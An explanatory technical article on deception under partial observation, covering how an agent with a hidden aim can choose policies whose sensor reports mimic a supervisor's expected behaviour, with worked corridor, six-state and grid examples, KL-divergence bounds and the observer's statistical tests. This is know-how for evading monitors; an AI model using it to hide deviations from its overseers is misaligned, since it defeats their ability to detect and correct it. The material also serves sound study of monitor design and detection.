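# Deception that exploits an observer's limited sensors

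## What does it mean to hide in what an observer cannot see?

Deception under partial observation is a topic in control theory, automated planning and robotics. An observer with limited sensors watches an agent, such as a robot, a vehicle or a program on a computer network, and expects it to behave in a certain way. The agent has a different aim. It knows what the sensors can and cannot distinguish, and acts so that their reports look much as they would if it were behaving as expected.

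Research on hiding from an observer's sensors is useful to both the agent that hides and the observer. In *Covert Planning against Imperfect Observers*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) have in mind a security patrol that must collect information without revealing its presence. Before trusting a monitoring system, a network administrator needs to know what an intruder who understands it could do unnoticed. In both cases, researchers compute the deceptive behaviour from a model instead of recording it in the field, so their results mostly describe an agent that knows its environment and the sensors well. A real agent that knows less may do worse.

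### The agent, the sensor and three corridors

The common model is the Markov decision process (MDP), a standard way to describe a task that involves chance. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state, and a table of probabilities P(s′ | s, a), each giving the chance that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The agent's task is either to collect reward along the way or to reach a set of states, sometimes while avoiding others.

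A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or a probability for each action, in every situation. A memoryless (or Markovian) policy depends only on the current state, while a policy with memory can also depend on what happened earlier, including what the observer has already seen.

Suppose an agent takes corridor A, B or C on every trip through a building. The observer expects it to choose A with probability 0.5, B with probability 0.3 and C with probability 0.2, independently on each trip. These probabilities are the reference policy, the behaviour the observer expects of a normal or obedient agent. The agent also has a hidden aim that it can advance only by taking C. The observer's one sensor reports "main" when the agent takes A and "side" when it takes B or C.

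The observation function is the rule that turns events into reports. In the corridor example it is deterministic and merges states, so two different states produce the same report. *On Almost-Sure Intention Deception Planning that Exploits Imperfect Observers* (2022) uses functions of this kind, which divide the states into groups and report only the group. Ma and colleagues also allow noise, giving each state, and each action in a state, its own probability distribution over possible reports. For example, a camera might report "side" on nine out of ten visits to a side corridor. A sensor that merges B and C will never distinguish them, however long the observer watches, but a noisy sensor that responds even slightly differently to B and C reveals a little information on each trip.

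Models also differ in whether the observer sees actions. In the corridor example it does not; if it did, it would see the choice of C at once. In *Deception in Supervisory Control* (Karabag, Ornik and Topcu, 2019), the supervisor sees every move the agent makes from state to state, but not the actions behind those moves. Because the same action can lead to different states by chance, the supervisor may mistake an odd move for bad luck. Other observers are limited in when they can look. In *Online Learning of Deceptive Policies under Intermittent Observation* (2025), the supervisor sees both state and action clearly, but only at certain moments. The agent does not know when the next observation will come, only that it will fall within a fixed window after the last one.

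Two states are observation-equivalent if they give the observer the same report, as B and C do, and two histories are observation-equivalent if they give the same sequence of reports. For policies, the idea has a loose and a strict version. The loose version, which the 2022 paper calls qualitative, requires only that every report sequence possible under one policy be possible under the other. An agent that takes C on nine trips out of ten and A on the tenth meets that standard, because "main" and "side" both still occur, but an observer who counted the reports would soon notice the difference.

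The strict version compares observation distributions. A policy's observation distribution gives the probability of every sequence of reports that the observer might receive while the agent follows that policy. Here the corridor agent has an opening:

| Corridor | Report | Reference policy | Deceptive policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | main | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | side | 0.3 | 0 |
| C | side | 0.2 | 0.5 |

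The agent now walks down C on half of its trips instead of a fifth, and never takes B. The observer still receives "main" half the time and "side" half the time, independently from trip to trip, so every sequence of reports is as likely as before. From here on, we call a policy deceptive if, like this one, it serves a hidden aim while its observations pass for those of expected behaviour. The agent can't take C any more often without taking A less often, which would make "main" reports less frequent.

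The source of the expectation varies. In Karabag and colleagues' work, a supervisor issues the reference policy as an instruction. In Ma and colleagues' work, the expectation is a "nominal" policy that describes the routine of ordinary users. The observer in *On Almost-Sure Intention Deception Planning* knows only what normal users want to achieve, and it accepts as normal any behaviour that would achieve it almost surely (with probability one). This expectation allows the agent a wider range of behaviour than a fixed set of frequencies would.

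The observer's belief, the last piece of the set-up, consists of the states it holds possible given the reports so far, either as a plain set or with a probability for each. After one "side" report the set is {B, C}. In a longer task the observer has to update the set at each step. *On Almost-Sure Intention Deception Planning that Exploits Imperfect Observers* gives a procedure for an observer who sees actions. The observer first removes the states from its current set in which no normal user would have taken the action it just saw. It then works out every state that could follow from the remaining ones and keeps those that agree with the new report. If the set becomes empty, no normal user could have produced what the observer saw, so the agent has given itself away.

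### The observer's test

An empty belief set proves that the agent is not behaving as expected. Usually, though, the observer has only statistical evidence that fits both "expected behaviour" and "something else" to some degree, and it must decide between them. It can raise a false alarm, flagging an agent that was behaving as expected, or it can miss an agent that was not. The detection probability is the chance that the test flags the agent when the agent follows its deceptive policy, so the chance of a miss is one minus the detection probability.

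In an example from Ma and colleagues, an agent takes ten actions, each "heads" or "tails". The observer expects a fair coin and rejects that hypothesis if it counts fewer than two heads or more than eight. A fair coin triggers this rule about 2% of the time. An agent that chooses heads with probability 0.7 triggers it about 15% of the time, so the observer usually misses it. To catch more such agents, the observer could either tighten the rule, which would also flag more innocent agents, or watch for longer.

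Counting heads suits coins. The general tool is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the reports y are under the two policies:

log Λ(y) = log P(y | deceptive policy) − log P(y | reference policy)

A positive log Λ(y) means that the reports fit the deceptive policy better. The observer flags the agent when log Λ(y) reaches a threshold c. Raising c reduces false alarms but increases misses. Karabag and colleagues note that no other test with the same false alarm rate catches more deceptive agents.

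In a sequential version of the test, the observer keeps collecting reports until a running total reaches one of two thresholds. The observer accepts the behaviour as normal at the lower threshold and declares a deviation at the upper one. Ma and colleagues define covertness using this test, and they count a run as detected even if its total ends between the thresholds. *Adversarial Decision-Making in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses sequential testing in a continuous-time setting, where one team steers towards its objective while trying to hide its intentions from the opposing team's test.

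To compute the ratio in the formula, the observer has to know the deceptive policy, and a real observer usually would not. Ma and colleagues deliberately assume this "informed observer" as a worst case for the agent. If the agent can evade an observer who knows exactly what to look for, it can also evade one who does not. But if a sensor would expose the agent to an informed observer, that is only weak evidence that it would expose the agent to a guard who has no idea what the agent is after.

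The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence condenses the comparison into one number. Write Q for the distribution of observations under the deceptive policy and R for the distribution under the reference policy. Then

KL(Q ‖ R) = Σ Q(y) · log( Q(y) / R(y) ),

where the sum runs over all possible observations y, and terms with Q(y) = 0 count as zero. This is the average log-likelihood ratio when the agent really is following the deceptive policy. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. It is infinite if the agent ever produces something that the reference policy never would, because a single such observation settles the matter. The order of Q and R matters as well: the average runs over the agent's behaviour, since that is what the observer gets to see.

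Over n independent runs, the expected log-likelihood ratio, which measures the observer's evidence against the agent, is n times the divergence of a single run. A small divergence therefore delays detection, and only a divergence of zero prevents it permanently. Karabag and colleagues also interpret the divergence in a second way. If a perfectly obedient agent made n runs, the chance that it would, by luck, achieve the hidden aim as often as the deceptive agent needs to is roughly exp(−n·KL), where KL is the smallest divergence at which a policy can serve that aim. An agent that minimises the divergence therefore behaves as the obedient agent most likely would if it achieved the aim that often by luck.

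The KL divergence is still an average, so a policy with a low divergence may sometimes push the ratio far above the threshold, which is what the agent wants to avoid. Karabag and colleagues claim only that their optimal policy is the hardest to detect "in expectation". Ma and colleagues limit the detection probability itself, which is closer to what the agent and the observer care about but harder to compute.

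Under the data processing inequality, no transformation of the observations can increase the KL divergence between two distributions. A sensor is such a transformation because it turns events into reports. Two policies are therefore never easier to tell apart through a sensor than by observing the events directly, and they may be much harder. The two policies in the table have zero divergence under the main-or-side sensor, but would have positive divergence under a sensor that distinguished B from C.

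### When concealment is deception

Researchers use "deception" for at least three aims, which do not always coincide. One is to look like a normal agent. *Online Learning of Deceptive Policies* defines deception as pursuing a task while keeping the observed statistics of one's behaviour close to those of the reference policy, and most of the work above studies the same aim.

An agent can also hide a single fact, such as which of several goals it is heading for, even if the observer knows it is up to something. Researchers on discrete event systems (models that move from one event to the next) study a closely related idea called opacity, which means that the observer cannot tell whether some property of the system holds. *On Almost-Sure Intention Deception Planning* distinguishes opacity, which leaves the observer unsure, from intention deception, which requires that the observer could take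 the behaviour for that of someone with a benign purpose.

The remaining aim is to plant a false belief, for example by walking towards a decoy. *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) treats planting and hiding as two settings of one planner. The agent's path suggests a wrong goal under "exaggeration" and keeps several goals plausible under "ambiguity".

The corridor example distinguishes all three. Suppose the agent takes C on every trip. It still hides one fact, since no report shows whether a given trip went down B or C. But it no longer looks normal, because "main" no longer appears in the record. And no policy could make the observer believe the agent was in the main corridor while it was in C, because the sensor always reports "side" there.

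An agent that merely stays within an observer's blind spots can arguably still deceive. Carson, in *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, describes deception roughly as intentionally causing someone to have false beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) lists as disputed whether deception must aim at false beliefs or may also consist in keeping someone from true ones. The agent in the table arguably deceives even under the narrower definition, which requires aiming at false beliefs. An observer who trusts the reference policy will wrongly think, at each "side" report, that B is the likelier corridor, and will go on wrongly thinking that the agent is obedient. One could object that the agent did not cause these beliefs, since the observer held them from the start. But the agent made them false by disobeying, and it chose how to disobey so that no report would correct them.

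On this understanding, concealment counts as deception when the observer has an expectation and the agent, for a hidden aim, chooses a departure from it that suits the observer's sensors. Someone who walks down an unwatched street, where nobody expects anything of them, deceives no one. A faulty robot that drifts into C half the time by accident does not deceive either, but it would produce the same reports as a deceiver, so the formulas for the reports cannot distinguish the two. Intention enters the mathematics only through the optimisation problem, in which the agent takes the observer's sensors into account.

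In the problem described here, the observer's sensors work as built. *Optimal sensor deception in stochastic environments with partial observability* (2025) studies tampering, a different problem in which a deceiver alters what a robot's sensors pick up to lead the robot to a decoy goal.

### From an observer who sees everything to one who does not

The idea that limited information makes room for deception is older than this line of work. *Deception in Non-Cooperative Games with Partial Information* (Hespanha, Ateşkan and Kızılocak, 2000) showed that a player can raise its payoff by manipulating the information its opponents receive. Later work in MDPs built on the definition in *Deception in Optimal Control* (Ornik and Topcu, 2018), which lets the agent's reward depend on its state, its action and what the adversary currently believes about the agent's intentions. If the adversary updates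 its belief from the current situation alone, deceiving it well becomes an ordinary planning problem on a larger state space, where each state pairs a real state with a belief.

In Ornik and Topcu's main example, robbers move on a grid towards one of three banks while the police watch every step and guess which bank is the target. At the target bank, the robbers gain 10 points for each step the police guess wrong and lose 10 for each step the police guess right. Robbers who take the shortest route and stay put eventually average −10 per step. The optimal deceptive policy averages about 3.9: the robbers stay at the bank until the police catch on, head towards another bank until the police change their guess, then return. This works indefinitely only because the police have no memory, a simplification that Ornik and Topcu acknowledge. Their definition has lasted, and *Repeated Deceptive Path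 Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026) still uses a reward that depends on the observer's belief.

The police in that example can see everything except the intention. In a second example from the same paper, the adversary knows the goal but cannot always see the agent, which can give up 5 points per step for camouflage that hides its position nine times out of ten. Under the computed policy, the agent approaches the goal camouflaged and stays there until the adversary spots it. It then walks away in full view so that the adversary follows, and creeps back to the goal.

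A year later, Karabag, Ornik and Topcu replaced beliefs about goals with a reference policy and a statistical distance from it. Their supervisor still saw every change of state, so the agent could hide only in randomness. In *Exploiting Partial Observability for Optimal Deception*, Karabag, Ornik and Topcu (2023) gave the supervisor only a partial view, so the agent could also hide in differences that the sensors never register. They posed deception as a hypothesis test and proved that finding the best deceptive policy in this setting is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large instance in reasonable time. *On Almost-Sure Intention Deception Planning* had already posed a version of the problem without averages, in which the agent must reach its goal with certainty while every sequence of sensor reports remains one that a normal user could have produced.

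## Can an agent reach its goal without ever looking abnormal?

An agent can reach its goal without ever looking abnormal with some sensors and from some starting points. *On Almost-Sure Intention Deception Planning that Exploits Imperfect Observers*, by Jie Fu of the University of Florida, shows how to tell when this is possible. The observer in the paper checks only whether a normal user could have produced the sensor reports, so the agent can do things that such a user would rarely do. But a policy is ruled out if even one of its possible runs produces reports that a normal user could not.

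### What a normal user might do

Fu calls the agent with the hidden aim the attacker. The attacker and the user each have a reach-avoid goal, which means reaching a state in a target set F without first entering a state in an unsafe set U. The user's sets are F₀ and U₀, and the attacker's are F₁ and U₁. Winning almost surely has no time limit. Someone who keeps trying a door that opens one time in ten gets through almost surely, even though it could take a hundred tries.

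The observer knows the user's goal but not which winning policy the user follows, and there may be infinitely many such policies. It therefore considers which actions are permissible. An action is permissible in a state if at least one almost-surely winning policy for the user sometimes takes that action in that state.

To find these actions, an algorithm first computes the user's winning region, the set of states from which the user can still win almost surely. It starts by treating every safe state as a candidate. Working backwards from the targets, it collects each candidate with an action that might lead to a state already collected and cannot lead outside the candidates. When it can add no more, it discards the candidates it did not collect and repeats the process with the rest, until a round discards nothing. The remaining candidates form the winning region, and an action is permissible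 exactly when all its possible outcomes lie in that region.

Fu proves that a user who gives every permissible action a positive probability still reaches the target almost surely. A detour is therefore never evidence of abnormal behavior, provided the user could still reach the target almost surely afterwards.

The attacker wants a policy that wins almost surely for its own goal while producing only reports that a user with a winning policy could have produced. Fu calls this non-revealing intention deception, because the observer does not learn that anyone is deceiving it. The attacker has a large information advantage, since it sees the true state and knows both the user's goal and the observer's sensors.

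### Pairing each state with a belief

Whether an action looks normal depends on where the observer thinks the agent is. Fu therefore builds a larger MDP in which each state is a pair (s, B), where s is the true state and B is the observer's belief set. The attacker can track B because it sees everything the observer sees.

Suppose the attacker takes action a in (s, B) and ends up in s″. This happens with the same probability P(s″ | s, a) as in the original MDP. For an observer who sees actions, the update procedure described earlier gives the new belief

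B′ = { s′ : s′ gives the same report as s″, and P(s′ | s°, a) > 0 for some s° in B where a is permissible }.

The true state affects this set only through the report it produces. An observer that cannot see actions must consider every permissible action in every state of B, so its new belief is usually larger than that of an observer that can see them.

An empty belief means exposure, so every pair (s, ∅) is unsafe, and the attacker can never leave it. The attacker's targets in the larger MDP are the pairs (s, B) with s in F₁ and B nonempty. The attacker now faces an ordinary reach-avoid problem in which it sees everything, and the backward search that found the user's winning region also solves this problem. Any policy the search finds that wins almost surely in the larger MDP also reaches the attacker's target almost surely in the original MDP, and the observer always has an innocent explanation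 until then.

### A case small enough to work by hand

Fu illustrates the construction with six states. The agent starts in state 1. The user wants to reach f₀ and the attacker wants to reach f₁. Neither has any unsafe states, but nobody can leave f₀ or f₁ after entering. The actions lead to these states:

| State | Action a leads to | Action b leads to | Permissible for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
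| 1 | 2 | 3 | a, b |
| 2 | 2 or 3 | f₀ or 4 | a, b |
| 3 | 4 | f₁ | a |

In state 4, the only permissible action is a, which takes the user to f₀. Action b is not permissible in state 3 because it leads to f₁, from which the user can never reach f₀. The observer's sensors cannot distinguish state 2 from state 3, or state 4 from f₁. Fu gives no transition probabilities because only which transitions are possible matters here.

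Suppose first that the observer sees actions. The attacker's quickest route is to choose b twice. But after the first b, the observer knows the agent is in state 3. No user would choose b there, so the second b leaves the observer's belief empty.

The attacker can do better by starting with a, which takes it to state 2. The observer knows the attacker is there. The attacker plays a again and lands in either 2 or 3. The sensors do not distinguish these states, so the observer's belief becomes {2, 3}. If the attacker is still in 2, it repeats a until it reaches 3, which eventually happens with probability one. Then it plays b and arrives in f₁.

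The observer takes b to rule out state 3, so it infers that the agent was in state 2. From 2, b leads to f₀ or 4. The report does not fit f₀, so the observer concludes that the agent is in 4. Its belief is now {4}, but the true state is f₁. The observer ruled out the true state because it assumed that only permissible actions occur, not because its sensors failed.

The deception does not last, however. A user in 4 would next play action a and appear in f₀, but the attacker is stuck in f₁ and keeps giving the same report. Applying the update rule once more leaves the belief empty. Fu's proofs cover a run only up to the attacker's first arrival at its target, which is enough for an attacker that needs to reach the target once but not for one that must stay there undetected.

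If the observer cannot see actions, the attacker can reach its goal in two steps without looking abnormal by playing b twice. After the first b, the observer's belief is {2, 3}, because a user might have played either action in state 1. After the second, the belief is {4}, because a user could have gone from 1 to 3 with b and then to 4 with a. If the observer can see actions, the attacker has to wait in state 2, and if a leads from 2 to 3 only one time in ten, the attack takes 12 steps on average.

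So seeing actions slows the attacker here but does not stop it. Fu's Lemma 2 shows that, in general, any non-revealing policy that works against an observer who sees actions also works against one who does not, because removing actions, or any other part of a report, cannot help the observer detect a deviation. The converse is false, since playing b twice works only against an observer who does not see actions.

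Fu's version for observers who cannot see actions still restricts the attacker to actions that would be permissible in at least one state the observer considers possible. This restriction is unnecessary because the observer could not notice a breach, and it may cause the method to miss some deceptive policies.

### Memory and computing cost

In the original MDP, the attacker's policy generally needs memory. In state 3, for example, action b succeeds if the belief is {2, 3} but exposes the attacker if the belief is {3}. The attacker therefore has to remember what the observer has seen, which the belief set summarizes completely. A finite memory is enough because a finite set of states has finitely many subsets.

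An MDP with n states has 2ⁿ possible beliefs, one for each subset of states, so the larger MDP can have up to n·2ⁿ states. Solving it takes time polynomial in its own size, so in the worst case the time is exponential in the size of the original MDP. The six-state example has 384 possible pairs of state and belief, but only nine of them occur when the observer sees actions.

Fu describes the exponential complexity as expected, given earlier results on planning under partial observation. *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2009), for example, is about whether an agent that sees only reports can reach a target with probability 1. It proves that deciding this is EXPTIME-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time, and that the agent may need exponentially large memory. This result does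 not carry over directly, because Fu's attacker sees the true state and only the observer's view is limited. It makes a much faster method for Fu's problem seem unlikely but does not rule one out.

### Three sensor layouts on a grid

Fu then tested the method on a grid of 25 cells:

| 0 (user's goal) | 1 (obstacle) | 2 | 3 | 4 (attacker's goal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 7 (obstacle) | 8 | 9 |
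| 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
| 15 | 16 (obstacle) | 17 (obstacle) | 18 | 19 |
| 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 |

The agent can move up, down, left or right. With probability p it moves in the intended direction, and otherwise it slips to one side. For example, an agent going up from cell 11 usually reaches cell 6 but may slip to 10 or 12. An agent that hits an outer wall stays where it is, and one that hits an obstacle is stuck. The user must reach cell 0 and avoid cell 4, while the attacker must reach cell 4. Because these goals conflict, an observer who could see every cell would detect the attacker.

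The observer's sensors follow a random schedule with four settings. At each step the schedule keeps its current setting with probability one half and otherwise switches to another. Each setting watches different cells:

| Setting | Layout (a) | Layout (b) | Layout (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–4 | 5–9 | 0–2 and 5–7 |
| 2 | 3, 8, 13, 18, 23 | 3, 8, 13, 18, 23 | 22–24 |
| 3 | 15–19 | 5–9 | 0–2 and 5–7 |
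| 4 | 1, 6, 11, 16, 21 | 3, 8, 13, 18, 23 | 22–24 |

Layouts (b) and (c) thus amount to two sensors that take turns on a schedule the agent's actions don't affect. *Deceptive Planning Exploiting Inattention Blindness* (Karabag, Milzman and Topcu, 2025) instead studies an observer who picks its sensors at each step according to what it already believes.

Fu used two types of sensor. A yes/no sensor reports only whether the agent is somewhere in the watched cells. An exact-position sensor reports which of the watched cells the agent is in, if it is in any. The observer knows where the agent starts. A start cell counts as winning if the attacker has a non-revealing policy from there whatever setting the schedule begins in. These are the results (Fu gives no unit for the computation times, which are presumably in seconds):

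| Layout | Sensor type | Actions | Winning start cells | Computation time | States in the larger MDP | Winning states among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | yes/no | unseen | 20–24 | 0.233 | 1,091 | 374 |
| (b) | yes/no | unseen | 5, 10, 15, 20–24 | 0.4086 | 1,339 | 682 |
| (c) | yes/no | unseen | 5, 10, 15, 20–24 | 0.0569 | 497 | 340 |
| (c) | exact position | unseen | 20–24 | 0.0415 | 359 | 170 |
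| (c) | exact position | seen | none | 0.0562 | 519 | 20 |

For layouts (a) and (b), no start cell is winning once the observer sees actions. Fu does not report results for layout (c) with yes/no sensors and visible actions, so it is unclear whether seeing actions would also rule out every start cell there. The larger MDPs have far fewer states than the 33.6 million possible subsets of 25 cells.

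In layouts (b) and (c), with yes/no sensors and unseen actions, the attacker can win from only eight of the 25 cells, but these are all the cells outside the user's own goal where a normal user could plausibly start. A user who insists on being sure of avoiding the obstacles and cell 4 can start only in the left-hand column or the bottom row. From any other cell, a slip can carry the user into an obstacle or cell 4, or into a cell from which it can no longer be sure of avoiding them. An agent that starts outside that column and row therefore looks abnormal at once. Apart from the user's goal, the column and row contain exactly the eight winning cells in the table.

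The same reasoning explains how the attacker avoids detection. To reach cell 4, it must go up the right-hand side of the grid, where such a user never goes. But a yes/no sensor covering the whole second row gives the same "yes" for cell 9 as for cell 5, where a user might well be. In layout (c), no sensor ever covers the right-hand column above cell 24. In sample runs with that layout, the observer's belief no longer included the attacker's true cell by the time the attacker was about to reach its goal.

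Visible actions hurt the attacker so much because a careful user has only one permissible action in cells 21 to 24. That action is "down", into the wall, which leaves the user in place unless it slips sideways. Any other action risks an upward move out of the winning region. The attacker must eventually move up, so it has to choose something other than "down", and an observer who sees this and knows roughly where the agent is will catch it. With layout (c), exact positions and visible actions, 20 winning states remain in the larger MDP. In all of them the observer is unsure which cell the agent is in. The observer knows the start cell, so the attacker cannot begin in any of these states.

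This notion of a normal user is questionable. A real user might accept a small risk of hitting an obstacle and walk left along the bottom row. An observer who follows Fu's rules and sees actions would mistake that user for an attacker.

Fu also measured how long a successful attack takes by running the fastest non-revealing policy in each case. With yes/no sensors and unseen actions, the attacker needed longer against layout (a), where the observer narrowed its belief more often, than against layout (b), where the observer was uncertain most of the time. The attacker was much faster against layout (c). These comparisons come from single sample runs, so the differences are only rough.

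An empty entry in the table means only that no policy is certain to get the attacker to cell 4 unexposed. The building may still be unsafe, because a policy that succeeds 99 times in 100 would not appear in the results. In the conclusion, Fu suggests computing policies with a low probability of revealing the attacker's intention, which may be more practical.

### Possible, but too improbable to believe

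The method's main weakness is that a belief in the form of a set gives equal weight to a state where a normal user would almost always be and one where it would almost never be. Shi, Udupa and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Information-Theoretic Opacity in Markov Decision Processes*, call yes-or-no standards of secrecy "often inadequate" in systems that involve chance. In their example, two paths through a system produce the same reports, but the path with probability 0.99 passes through a secret state and the path with probability 0.01 avoids it. The yes-or-no standard counts the secret as safe, even though anyone who knows the odds can be 99% sure that the system passed through the secret state. Their objection is about opacity, but it applies just as well to an agent that wants to pass for a normal user.

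The six-state example has this weakness. Suppose that action b in state 2 leads to f₀ half the time and to 4 the other half, and that the observer sees actions. A normal user who plays b while the belief is {2, 3} must be in 2, so about half of these moves end with the report for f₀. The attacker always plays b from 3, so its moves never end with that report. One trip is not enough to tell them apart, but suppose the agent makes ten such trips and the record of each stops on arrival. The chance that a normal user's ten moves would all miss f₀ is 1 in 1,024. The observer needs to know only how the environment behaves to use this test, not anything about the user's habits.

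A related problem is that Fu's proofs do not establish everything the definition requires. The definition requires that every report sequence the attacker can produce be possible under some winning user policy, and that every sequence possible under that policy be one the attacker can produce. The proofs establish only the first condition. The second fails in the six-state example, because any user policy that explains the attacker's reports must sometimes produce the report for f₀, which the attacker never produces. An observer who checks only for impossible reports will not notice that this one is missing.

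Sometimes a single trip is enough, but then the user's habits matter. Suppose action a leads from 2 to 3 one time in ten, and normal users in state 2 choose a or b with equal probability. An attacker waiting in state 2 has a 39% chance of playing a at least ten times there before it can move on. A normal user has about a 1 in 2,600 chance of playing a ten times in a row without leaving the group {2, 3}, so anyone who knew these habits would be suspicious. However, a user who always plays a would show the same ten moves as often as the attacker, and that policy also wins almost surely. Fu's observer knows only the user's goal, so it has no reason to find ten such moves in a row suspicious.

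Kiefer and Sistla (2015), in *Distinguishing Hidden Markov Chains*, study when a statistical observer can tell two random processes apart. A hidden Markov chain is a random process whose states can't be seen directly, only the reports they produce. If the user and the attacker each follow a fixed policy with finite memory, their reports form two such chains. Two chains are distinguishable if an observer can make its chance of confusing them as small as it likes by watching one sequence of reports for long enough. Kiefer and Sistla show that a computer can check this in polynomial time, and that for distinguishable chains the chance of error falls exponentially with the number of reports. So an attacker can pass Fu's test on every run and still be almost certain to be detected over a long enough record.

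To do this, the observer must know both chains, including the attacker's, and have a long record. But Fu's attacker is finished as soon as it reaches its target. If it succeeds in two steps and never returns, the observer may have too few reports for any statistical test. The risk of detection therefore grows much more over time for an attacker that has to linger or repeat its task than for one that strikes once.

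The yes-or-no standard has the advantage that an observer who raises the alarm only when its belief is empty never accuses an innocent user, provided every user follows a policy that wins almost surely. Engineers who diagnose faults from partial observations face a similar choice. *Accurate approximate diagnosability of stochastic systems* distinguishes exact diagnosis, which must detect a fault almost surely and never report one that did not happen, from approximate diagnosis, which allows a small probability of error when it reports a fault. Fu's attacker exploits an observer who will not risk a false accusation, whereas an observer who tolerates a few can catch behaviour that is merely improbable.

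Fu left open how the yes-or-no approach connects to the statistical one. Fu's later work with Ma and colleagues uses the statistical approach, which requires an observer who knows how normal users behave as well as what they want.

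## How closely can what the observer sees be made to match expected behaviour?

An observer who knows how normal users behave, and not only what they want, can check whether each report arrives as often as it should. In their 2023 paper on partial observability, Karabag and colleagues study the best an agent can do against such an observer. With the KL divergence as the measure of evidence, the agent's problem is to

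minimise KL(Q ‖ R) over all policies, subject to P(hidden task achieved) ≥ ν.

As before, Q is the distribution of observations under the agent's policy, and R is the distribution under the reference policy. ν is the success probability the agent requires.

In the corridor example, one line of arithmetic gives each policy's divergence. The values below are for one trip, in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

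| Probabilities of A, B, C | Observer sees every corridor | Main-or-side sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 (reference) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.458 | 0 |
| 0.3125, 0.1875, 0.5 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1.609 | 0.693 |

The observer expects the agent to take C on one trip in five, so an agent that always takes C has a divergence of log 5, or 1.609. With the merged sensor, the observer always sees "side", which it expects half the time, so the divergence falls to log 2, or 0.693.

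The two policies that take C on half of all trips show how much the best disguise depends on the sensor. If the observer sees every corridor, the agent should cut A and B in proportion, which gives 0.223. If the observer has the merged sensor, the agent should take all the extra trips from B and leave A alone. But if the agent does this and the observer can in fact see every corridor, it produces evidence against itself twice as fast as it would have with proportional cuts.

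Probine, Karabag and Topcu (2024), in *A Decentralized Shotgun Approach for Team Deception*, give a rough conversion from divergence to suspicion. If the supervisor initially believes with probability p that the agent is deceptive, then after m runs that probability is about

p / (p + (1 − p) · exp(−m · KL)).

With p = 0.01, an agent that always takes C pushes the supervisor's suspicion above one half after three trips in full view, or after seven behind the merged sensor. An agent that splits its trips evenly between A and C pushes it above one half after about ten trips in full view, but never does so behind the merged sensor.

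### When the observer sees every move

Karabag, Ornik and Topcu (2019), in *Optimal Deceptive and Reference Policies for Supervisory Control*, solved the problem for a supervisor who sees every change of state but not the actions behind it. They work with expected visit counts instead of action probabilities. Let x(s, a) be the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s during a run. Adding over actions gives x(s), the expected number of visits to s. Weighting each action by its transition probabilities gives x(s, s′), the expected number of moves from s to s′. If r(s′ | s) is the probability of that move under the reference policy, the divergence between the two distributions of paths is

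KL = Σ x(s, s′) · log( x(s, s′) / (x(s) · r(s′ | s)) ),

where the sum runs over all pairs of states. After reaching its target, the agent has no more reason to deviate and copies the reference policy, so only the states before that point matter.

The constraints are linear in the counts. The agent must leave each state as often as it enters it, plus once more for the starting state. The expected number of moves into the target, which is the success probability, must be at least ν. The objective is convex, meaning that averaging the counts of two solutions never gives a divergence above the average of their divergences. In a convex problem every local minimum is a global minimum, and standard software finds it in time polynomial in the size of the MDP. The resulting policy takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a)/x(s).

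Memory doesn't help the agent here if the reference policy is memoryless. Karabag and colleagues prove that for any policy that achieves the task with the required probability, some memoryless policy does so with no greater divergence. They also give a test for whether the agent can keep the divergence finite. The test removes every action that might produce a move the reference policy never makes, then checks whether the remaining actions still allow the required success probability.

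In a small example, the action that the supervisor prescribes reaches the agent's target with probability 0.1, while another action reaches it for certain. The agent wants a success probability of 0.2. If it always takes the certain action, its behaviour diverges from the prescribed behaviour by 2.30 nats. But it needs to take that action only 11% of the time, which reduces the divergence to 0.04 nats. Most of the divergence in the first plan came from succeeding far more often than the agent needed to.

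A team can exploit the same effect. Probine and colleagues consider agents that act independently and succeed as a team if at least one of them reaches its target. Suppose each agent faces the small problem just described and the team wants to succeed with probability 0.9. A single agent would have a divergence of 1.76 nats. Ten agents can each aim for a success probability of about 0.21, with a divergence of 0.05 nats each. The total is only 0.49 nats, even for a supervisor who pools the evidence from all ten. Part of this reduction comes simply from having more agents, since at least one of ten obedient agents would succeed 65% of the time.

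### What a partial view changes

When sensors merge states, many hidden histories can lie behind one sequence of reports y. The probability of y is the sum over all of them:

Q(y) = Σ P(h), over all histories h that produce y.

The divergence now contains the logarithm of a sum, which doesn't split into separate terms for each state. The expected visit counts no longer determine the divergence.

Suppose a building has two entrances and two exits. Under the reference policy, an agent uses entrance 1 or entrance 2 with equal probability, walks down the passage behind it and leaves by the exit with the same number. Sensors cover the entrances and exits but nothing in between. The deceptive agent has to visit a vault that connects to both entrances and both exits.

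One policy picks an entrance at random, goes to the vault and picks an exit at random. In half of its runs the entrance and exit numbers differ, which never happens with an obedient agent, so the divergence is infinite. Another policy picks an entrance at random, remembers it and leaves by the matching exit. Its reports have exactly the reference distribution, so the divergence is zero. Yet both policies have the same expected visit counts, with half a visit to each entrance and exit and one to the vault.

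Memory does not help against an observer who sees every move, but it can help a great deal when the observer's sensors are limited. Without memory, the vault agent does best by always entering and leaving through door 1, or always through door 2. Either policy has a divergence of 0.693 nats. Averaging their action probabilities gives a policy that picks the entrance and exit at random, which has infinite divergence. The problem is therefore not convex in the policy's action probabilities, and an algorithm that improves a policy by small steps can stop at one much worse than the best.

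The difficulty is in searching over policies, not in summing over histories. For a fixed memoryless policy, the agent can quickly compute the probability of any one report sequence by keeping a running table of the joint probability of each hidden state and the reports so far.

The agent could make the divergence convex again by treating each pair of a state and a complete record of past reports as a single state. Q(y) would then be the total visit count of the pairs whose record is y. This total is linear in the visit counts, so the divergence would be convex in them. But after 20 yes-or-no reports there are more than a million possible records, and the agent would have to pair each one with every state it might be in.

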